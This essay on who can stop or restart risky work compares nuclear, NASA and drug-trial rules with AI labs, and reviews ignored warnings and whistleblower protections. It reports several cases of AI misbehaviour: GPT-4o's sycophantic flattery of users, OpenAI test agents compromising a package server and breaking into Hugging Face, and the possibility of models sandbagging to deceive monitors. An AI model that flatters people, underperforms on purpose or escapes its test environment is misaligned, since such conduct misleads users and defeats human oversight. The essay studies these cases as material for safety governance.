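Who decides appeals against a safety veto matters as much as the veto itself. At NASA's launch site on Wallops Island in Virginia, a programme that disputes a range safety ruling must appeal to successively more senior safety authorities, according to NASA's *GSFC-STD-8009 Tailoring Matrix* (2023). If the programme's own managers heard the appeal, they would be deciding a dispute that affects their own deadline.

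Both chains, however, report to NASA's Administrator. In June 2006 the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't fight the decision further, because the astronauts could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

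The system gave Griffin, who made the decision, the objections in writing and under the objectors' names. One safe flight doesn't prove that he was right. NASA doesn't seem to publish how often its technical authorities refuse an approval or are overruled.

### Why restarting should be harder than stopping

When an alarm first sounds, people know little and waiting may be dangerous, so it makes sense to let one person on shift act alone. Once the work has stopped, there is usually time to find out more. But the people who run the operation often feel the most pressure to resume.

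Nuclear rules separate the decision to shut down from the decision to restart for this reason. Under the IAEA guide, a plant may restart after a trip only when it has identified the cause and someone other than the shift supervisor has verified that the reactor is safe. The guide says the supervisor should "never be given the authority" to restart without that check. At Millstone and Salem, two of the plants in the 1997 audit, the owners shut the reactors down themselves, but the NRC would not let them restart until they had dealt with long-standing safety problems.

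A drug company can pause its own trial but may need a regulator's agreement to restart it. AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials in September 2020 after a British volunteer fell ill. The UK trial resumed within a week and the American one in late October, each after the national regulator agreed.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026 would have failed the IAEA's test, because the company had not identified the cause.

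If restarting is too difficult, though, people may hesitate to stop. Toyota's workers can pull the cord thousands of times a week partly because most pulls delay work by only seconds. A lab could follow both examples by letting staff resume a run quickly after a minor alert, but requiring an independent check and a known cause after a serious one. Someone else would decide when the pause ended, so the responder who paused the run wouldn't have to defend its length.

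### One objection or three?

A lab also has to decide how many people must agree before work stops. Suppose three reviewers examine each model independently. Each spots a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models.

Suppose three people judge independently, and each catches 60% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. If any one of them may stop the work, a danger gets through only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so they catch about 94% of dangers. They also halt about 14% of safe models, because the chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95³, or about 86%. If all three must agree to stop it, they catch only 0.6³, or about 22%, of dangers and halt about 0.01% of safe models.

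The table applies these rates to an invented set of 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Rule for stopping | Dangers caught | Safe models halted | Out of 20 dangerous models | Out of 980 safe models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 19 | 140 |
| Any two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 13 | 7 |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 4 | 0 |

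Requiring two of the three reviewers to object catches more dangerous models and causes fewer needless halts than relying on one reviewer. Letting any one of the three stop work catches nearly six more dangerous models than requiring two objections, but causes about 133 more needless halts, or about 23 for each extra dangerous model caught. Letting any one reviewer stop work is therefore the better rule if releasing a dangerous model would do more harm than 23 needless halts, as it clearly would for the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks describe.

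As a compromise, four reviewers could work in two pairs, modeled on the reactor's two trip channels, with a halt whenever at least one member of each pair objects. With the same error rates, they would catch 71% of dangers and halt just under 1% of safe models.

Anthropic's joint approval of Risk Reports works like the "any one" rule, with two reviewers instead of three. In OpenAI's advisory group, only the chair's judgement counts, however many members object.

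All of these figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on one test report, which leaves out the crucial evidence in a quarter of dangerous cases. When the evidence is there, each reviewer spots the danger 80% of the time. Each still catches 60% of dangers overall, but together they catch only 74% instead of 94%. No number of such reviewers could catch more than 75%. Range safety rules address this by requiring separate tracking data. A lab could have a second team run its own tests, which would help more than adding another reviewer of the same report.

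### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The biggest difference is that AI labs lack agreed physical limits. Engineers can measure a reactor's pressure and calculate when a pipe will burst, but no one knows how a model's score on a biology test relates to the number of people it might help to kill.

But this difference applies mostly to tests of ability. Automatic stops and on-call authority should transfer fairly well to containment alarms, because a containment breach is a matter of fact, like a rocket crossing a boundary. Ambiguous test results are more like drug trial data, which outsiders interpret against limits set beforehand.

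Labs also have no long record of failures to study before they train a much more capable model. The nuclear industry can study hundreds of scrams, and range safety analysts have to estimate the probability of each credible failure before a launch. Without comparable data, a lab's precise risk calculations are less trustworthy, but that is a poor reason to demand more proof before stopping. Under NASA's criteria, not knowing where a rocket is can itself justify ending the flight.

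Unlike a rocket, a model might also be deliberately deceiving its operators by sandbagging. Labs therefore need evidence from outside the system they are monitoring, such as network logs, even more than a launch range does.

A third difference is that no regulator licenses training runs. The NRC inspects each reactor for thousands of hours a year under its baseline programme, and a plant that exceeds a safety limit needs the NRC's consent to restart. No agency has to approve the restart of a training run, so a lab that copied the nuclear rules would have to give the powers to stop and restart to different people within its own organisation. The lab would also decide how independent those people were.

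A lab can often save a model's state and resume training later with little loss beyond the idle chips, whereas destroying a rocket is irreversible and an emergency reactor shutdown loses days of output. If reactor operators can stop work at a cost of millions of dollars, the cost of a short pause is a weak argument against letting a lab engineer order one.

### Risk owners, board oversight and internal audit

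*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing several of these safeguards into AI companies. Developers would set a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed, and work out which protections each level of ability requires. If a company couldn't achieve those protections, it would have to pause development. The rule would apply during training because an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may become dangerous before it enters service.

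They would divide responsibility among four roles:

- A risk owner is a senior manager who is personally responsible for one risk, such as cyberattacks, and follows set rules on whether to proceed.
- A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the managers' decisions, but doesn't make those decisions.
- A committee of the board oversees senior management.
- Internal auditors may investigate any process in the company and report to the board's audit committee rather than to the managers they examine.

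Under this scheme, the risk owner for containment would have had to decide whether the test could continue after OpenAI's network alert of 27 June 2026. The chief risk officer could have asked what the agents were doing on the package server. Auditors could later have sampled dismissed alerts and told the board how many had deserved more attention.

One objection is that most of these arrangements are too slow for the first hours after an alarm. The proposal calls for a clear escalation process for rapid decisions, but the risk owner would still have to authorize the people on call to act.

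Another weakness is that AI risk is hard to quantify. The US aviation regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance for AI too, with companies setting their own in the meantime, but they concede that linking a model's abilities to a probability of harm remains difficult. A company could produce an impressive figure from guesses and use it to justify a launch. Outsiders could at least dispute a published figure, though. The researchers point out that companies now reveal their tolerance only indirectly, through the protections they choose.

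Banking also gives reason for caution. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had risk officers, board committees and auditors, and many still took ruinous risks. Lehman Brothers moved its chief risk officer aside in 2007, the year before it collapsed. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors may lack technical expertise, and that risk management can become "purely performative" without independent checks. They also recommend outside auditors, but an auditor can only report that managers ignored a warning.

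The proposal also conflicts with Anthropic's arrangement. Campos and colleagues want the chief risk officer to stay out of risk decisions, because someone who has approved a launch can't easily criticise it afterwards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves such decisions and so can block them. An adviser without a veto is more independent but easier to ignore. A company could avoid much of this conflict by giving its risk officer the power to stop work but no part in approving it. The officer would never have to defend a launch, and managers who wanted to resume work would have to persuade someone else, such as the board.

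## Why do organisations dismiss or delay warnings?

Stop authority is little use if its holder never receives the warning, or receives it and asks for more proof than anyone can supply. Both happened in two space shuttle accidents and at a nuclear plant in Ohio, where competent people had noticed signs of trouble in time to act. OpenAI made similar decisions about a model and a user in 2025.

### Who has to prove what?

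NASA planned to launch the shuttle Challenger on the morning of 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly and let hot gas through. In a teleconference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

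The evidence was worrying but thin. Soot had blown past the seals on the 53°F flight, but some had also blown past them on a flight at 75°F. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor, Thiokol, to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch, but that he wouldn't go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April.

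Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. One of its executives told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A booster joint failed the next morning, and all seven people aboard Challenger died.

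A contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Describing that evening, Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the reversal until days after the call. The evidence had hardly changed during those thirty minutes, but it now supported a different decision. Inconclusive evidence is enough to delay a launch when the contractor must prove that the rocket is safe, but not when it must prove that the rocket is dangerous.

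The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met this demand. Five of the joints held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Suppose the cold gave each of six joints an independent 3% chance of failing (an invented figure). Any one joint would almost certainly hold, but the chance of losing the shuttle would be 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%.

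### How an anomaly becomes normal

NASA's managers found the engineers' fear unreasonable partly because they were used to damaged O-rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her 1996 book about the launch, called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation sees a departure from its standards, nothing terrible follows, and it gradually comes to accept the departure. Engineers kept adjusting the joint and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Unlike alarm fatigue, this process doesn't require false alarms, since the O-ring damage was real every time.

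NASA's procedures reinforced the habit. In 1985 the agency put a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Each project had to log anomalies and report them to his office, but the booster project had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it filed no reports.

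Mulloy also argued that the existing launch rules had worked on 24 flights. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because even if each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, there would be a 29% chance of 24 successes in a row.

Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, describes her as arguing against the popular story that managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Another sociologist, Charles Perrow, later objected that her explanation substituted culture for power. The engineers argued against accepting the risk that night, and managers who had a schedule to meet and a customer to satisfy overruled them. The Presidential Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

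Vaughan's account explains the years of waivers better than it explains the last evening, where Perrow's objection is convincing. Her concept is also easier to apply after an accident than before one, because every complex machine has anomalies that engineers rightly accept. A useful test is whether an organisation accepts an anomaly because it understands the cause, or only because nothing bad has happened yet.

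### Warnings lost between ranks

On 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three requests that went up the hierarchy by different routes. The head of the group that reviewed launch film asked one shuttle manager, and a contractor's manager asked another. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his superiors in the engineering department. The first two requests led managers to contact the Defense Department, which began preparing.

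Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, but she hadn't asked the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the military's work within 90 minutes of requesting it.

The message also became less clear as it was passed down. Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request, although Ham later said she hadn't known of that request. The team's other co-chair heard that only a "mandatory need" would justify images, and when investigators asked what that meant, most members shrugged. The team had to show that the damage was bad before it could get the pictures it needed to find out how bad it was. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

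On 24 January the team presented its analysis to a full room, with more engineers lining the hallway. The team had found no threat to the flight, but stressed that it didn't know where the foam had struck. It had also used software calibrated on debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. An hour later a manager summarised the findings to Ham's team without the charts, and nobody asked a technical question. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

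Ham had also said that nobody could repair the wing even if it was damaged, which made looking for damage seem pointless. The investigators later judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

### The arithmetic of relay

Before Challenger's launch, the engineers' warning had to get past four managers to reach Jesse Moore, NASA's head of spaceflight: Thiokol's booster manager, Mulloy, Mulloy's superior Stanley Reinartz, and Aldrich. Suppose each manager independently passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the top is

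0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

Each manager is fairly reliable, yet the warning gets through only 41% of the time. In the Challenger case, it stopped with Mulloy and Reinartz. They phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 the night before the launch to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the question resolved at his level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known.

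If a warning must pass through four managers and each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, about 41% get through. Removing two of the managers raises that to 64%, and adding a second, independent chain of four raises it to 65%. To get 80% of warnings through a single chain of four, each manager would have to pass on about 95%.

Managers have a reason to filter concerns, since most are minor and a chief executive can't hear all of them. If each of the four managers in the chain passes on 80% of real warnings and half of the false ones, the chain lets through only 6% of the false warnings but loses 59% of the real ones. That may be a good trade-off for routine problems, but not for a danger that could kill the crew.

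A second route helps only if it leads to someone who judges the warning differently. Columbia's engineers used three routes, but Ham could block all three. The 0.8 figure is also too high in one respect, because a diluted warning counts as delivered. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard on the morning of Challenger's launch that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Similarly, in July 2026 OpenAI's leaders knew about a compromised server but not about the agents' message board.

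### Waiting for proof that only a stop can provide

In August 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, asked the owners of certain reactors to check for cracks in the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's steel lid. They had to do this by 31 December or justify waiting. The check required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March.

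All six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. In November the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. But the agency believed it needed direct proof that Davis-Besse was leaking before it could order a shutdown under the rule against such leaks. The auditors called this a Catch-22, because nobody could get the proof without shutting the reactor down. The NRC dropped the order when FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February.

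In March 2002 FirstEnergy found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the six-inch-thick reactor lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water, and it had begun to bulge. The plant stayed shut for two years.

A risk calculation had made the delay look safer than it was. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle breaking loose at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that this would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 144,000 for the 47 extra days.

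In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent*, NRC risk analyst Long (2003) explained why these figures deserved little trust. The analysis before the inspection covered 65 of the 69 nozzles, leaving out the one that had developed the most dangerous kind of crack and the two where leaks had corroded the lid. Long also noted that the same method would not have justified the five-month wait the NRC had already allowed, so it could hardly justify another 47 days.

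Long was one of three staff who supported the order in a show of hands at which managers outnumbered technical reviewers. On a second question, everyone agreed that a nozzle wasn't likely to break loose by 16 February. The NRC's chairman later cited unanimous agreement that there was "no significant safety concern" (Meserve, 2003, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*). Long had agreed only that an accident was unlikely, which is a much weaker claim.

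The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had informally come to require absolute proof before shutting a plant. Meserve denied this and wrote that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified the delay. Long answered that an order to inspect is a request for information, so the agency shouldn't need that information before issuing the order. An AI lab could similarly require less evidence to pause and investigate than to cancel a model.

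### When the measurements look good

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company weighed the testers' impressions against these results and decided to launch, but it doesn't say who made the decision.

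The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers were worried about tone and style but hadn't identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process included no test for it. The favourable results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because a flattering model is likely to please people in a trial. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up ratings to the model's training, which probably helped to cause the problem, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal that had distorted it. Boisjoly had also been unable to quantify his concern, and in both cases the people deciding gave more weight to evidence that was easier to count.

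### A worry below the threshold

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company considered alerting Canadian police, as it confirmed in The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. It banned the account but didn't contact the police, because it saw no "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for doing so.

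In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Altman apologised to the town in April.

A high threshold for calling the police has a purpose, since a police visit can be frightening and many people who write about violence intend none. But it left only two options, calling the police or not calling them, even though the risk was a matter of degree. A company could add a step in between, such as a second review by a threat-assessment specialist.

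It's also unclear who decided against alerting the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to do so. According to Fortune's summary (2026), the group made the decision, but The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management.

Survivors who sued in September allege that OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). British Columbia has sued too, and its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was without seeing the chats.

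### The warnings that came to nothing

The public knows about most of these warnings because of what happened afterwards. Suppose managers across an industry dismiss 1,000 safety concerns, of which ten are right. Ten disasters follow, and ten inquiries each find that somebody had given a correct warning. The other 990 concerns lead to no inquiry. Someone who reads only the inquiries would think that dismissed warnings are always right, although 99% of them are wrong in this example.

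Hindsight bias makes this worse. People tend to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't know.

Meserve used this argument to defend the NRC. Its staff had worried about cracks, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody had known about the hole, so blaming the staff for it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". This is a fair defence against the charge that they knowingly tolerated a corroded lid, but some criticisms don't depend on the hole. Long had warned before the decision that the risk models were too undeveloped to rely on, and the auditors found that even the NRC's own risk estimate exceeded the level it generally accepted.

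It is fairer to judge a dismissed warning by what the organisation could have known that day, whether it applied its usual standard, and how much disruption finding out more would have caused. NASA's managers did badly on the last two. Before Challenger's launch, they expected engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when engineers normally had to prove that it was safe. They also declined to have Columbia photographed, though this would mainly have interrupted some experiments. OpenAI could have delayed the GPT-4o update with little disruption while it investigated the testers' unease.

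The Tumbler Ridge decision is harder to assess. OpenAI says it applied its existing threshold, so the dispute is mainly about whether that threshold was too high. To settle it, someone would need to know how many similar accounts the company had flagged and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

There is good support for making checks routine, so that nobody has to argue for them. After Columbia, NASA inspected the shuttle's heat shield in orbit on every flight, so no engineer had to establish a "mandatory need" for the pictures. On the first of these flights, in 2005, the inspection revealed strips of filler sticking out between the tiles, and an astronaut pulled them out during a spacewalk.

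Hospitals have tried setting aside a time for staff to raise concerns. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist requires the team to pause before the first incision and discuss possible problems. In eight hospitals that adopted it, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. But when hospitals across Ontario introduced such checklists, deaths didn't fall significantly. One likely reason is that staff can tick the boxes without discussing the problems.

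There is less direct evidence that a written burden of proof works. Reactor operators work under such a rule and regularly shut reactors down, but their years of training and their licences may also explain this. The Challenger teleconference suggests the burden matters, since Thiokol's managers reversed their advice on nearly the same evidence. It also suggests that custom alone is too weak to keep the burden in place when an important customer pushes back.

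NASA's technical authorities address the relay problem by giving objections a separate route to the agency's leaders, and the objections to Discovery's 2006 launch reached them.

Other remedies are largely untested. In 2004 the auditors recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and the NRC disagreed. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI promised to block launches on "qualitative signals" even when its measurements look good. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but it has not publicly reported stopping a launch only because experienced testers thought something was wrong.

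## What can employees do if their leaders will not act?

Employees who think their company has wrongly dismissed a warning can appeal to managers, report it anonymously, contact the board or a government, speak publicly, or resign. None of these steps stops a model by itself, because someone with the authority to stop it still has to act.

Suppose an engineer discovers that the safety team tested a three-week-old version of a model due to launch on Friday. On Monday the engineer asks for new tests, and the manager replies that the later training changed very little.

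### Could the engineer halt the launch?

No leading AI developer appears to have published a rule that lets an ordinary employee halt work, as a Toyota worker can by pulling a cord. OpenAI's 30-minute rule comes closest. It lets staff who receive a severe alert end an experiment, but it doesn't cover an engineer who objects to a launch.

The engineer might still refuse to take part. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone for "refusing to participate in misconduct" and counts intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct. If leaders knew the company's rules required new tests and skipped them anyway, the engineer could decline to prepare the release. If they honestly believed the old tests were good enough, this protection probably wouldn't apply. Either way, a colleague could prepare the release instead.

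### Appeals and anonymous reports

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that doesn't resolve a concern, an employee can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance consults experts on the subject, then may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

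Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision "based on sufficient information", not whether the model is safe. This can help the engineer, whose leaders may not know that the tests covered an older version. It helps less when leaders have seen all the evidence and accepted a risk that an employee considers reckless.

The process may also be too slow. OpenAI aims to reply to reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but its policy sets no deadline for reviewing AI safety concerns. If Compliance takes a week to review the engineer's report, customers will already have the model.

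Anthropic gave its staff a new version of its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in February 2026 and published it in March. The new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might breach the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Employees and board members can report suspected breaches, and outside research partners and evaluators apparently can too. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote.

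The narrow scope matters more now that Anthropic has given up its general commitment to halt. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer follow every required step and then accept a risk that an employee thinks is far too high, they haven't breached the policy, so the employee has nothing to report under it. Even a breach may be awkward to report, because the officer who receives the reports also approves many of the decisions that staff might report. Staff can take a complaint about the officer to a board member instead.

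### Going to the board

Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee. With four days left, the engineer's best internal option may be to write directly to a committee member, since the committee can halt a release. An employee reportedly told OpenAI's directors about Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India, but only after the test had begun.

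Anthropic's directors could question the executives but have no general power to stop a model.

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

Whistleblower laws limit what a company can do to someone who reports a danger. They don't require the company to stop while anyone investigates.

| Law | Whom does it protect? | What may they disclose? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and certain colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
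| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Current and former workers, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others connected through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or a public authority; the public only in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers |

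SB 53 might not protect the engineer, whose job is to launch models rather than assess their risks. But an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute to the government or a manager. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so skipping a test promised in the framework could count as a breach, though employees would have less to report if their company's framework is vague.

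SB 53 makes retaliation against the employees it covers hard to defend in court. Once an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a danger, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. These deadlines are more useful for a lasting problem than for a launch that is days away.

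The EU directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to rely on it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect more people than SB 53 and cover dangers that break no law. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it as of early December 2026.

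### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in a letter that existing whistleblower protections were too narrow. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. Whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", they wrote, but governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*).

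They asked companies to make four promises, which AI News lists:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company, or retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk;
- to provide an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts;
- to let staff voice concerns publicly, while protecting trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

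OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It had already met part of the first demand. In May 2024 reporters revealed that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. After protests, OpenAI released former employees from these agreements. Jacob Hilton, who signed the letter, credited the company for this but warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

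OpenAI has made the least progress on the fourth demand. Its current policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its review of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job.

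Korbak, Wang and Balesni then wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that former colleagues were afraid to do things that had been normal a month earlier. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were pretexts. OpenAI denied this.

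Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since a message can raise a safety concern and also contain information the sender wasn't allowed to share. But the case reveals a gap in the protections. OpenAI's policy and SB 53 both protect reports to public authorities, but METR is a private nonprofit, so staff who help outside evaluators depend on the company's own rules about what they may share. If those rules are unclear, cautious employees will say less, and the outside review will be weaker.

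### The autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though not fake, because researchers who see the hazards keep working in the belief that a rival would otherwise get ahead.

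Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). The timing suggests that he was sincere. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considered the risk from current models low, but wrote that Anthropic was trying its best and had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

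David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He praised his colleagues but thought the company was moving too quickly between launches to take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

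Both men criticised how their companies worked in general and did not describe a particular warning that an executive had rejected. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of pressure inside the labs than of who overruled whom.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports Anthropic's point.

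### Should worried staff leave?

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the 2024 letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Employees who leave take their skills away from a company they believe is acting dangerously. They can also criticise it without fearing for their jobs, although confidentiality agreements still apply.

The main objection to resigning is that it removes the people most likely to raise an alarm. Suppose ten safety researchers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw. The chance that at least one of them will notice it is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If five of them leave and the company doesn't replace them, that falls to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance of missing the flaw roughly triples.

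But noticing a flaw helps only if leaders act. If they act on half the warnings, the five departures lower the chance of stopping the dangerous model from about 45% to 34%. If they act on one warning in twenty, the chance falls only from about 4.5% to 3.4%. The case for staying therefore depends heavily on whether leaders listen, and employees can judge that better than outsiders.

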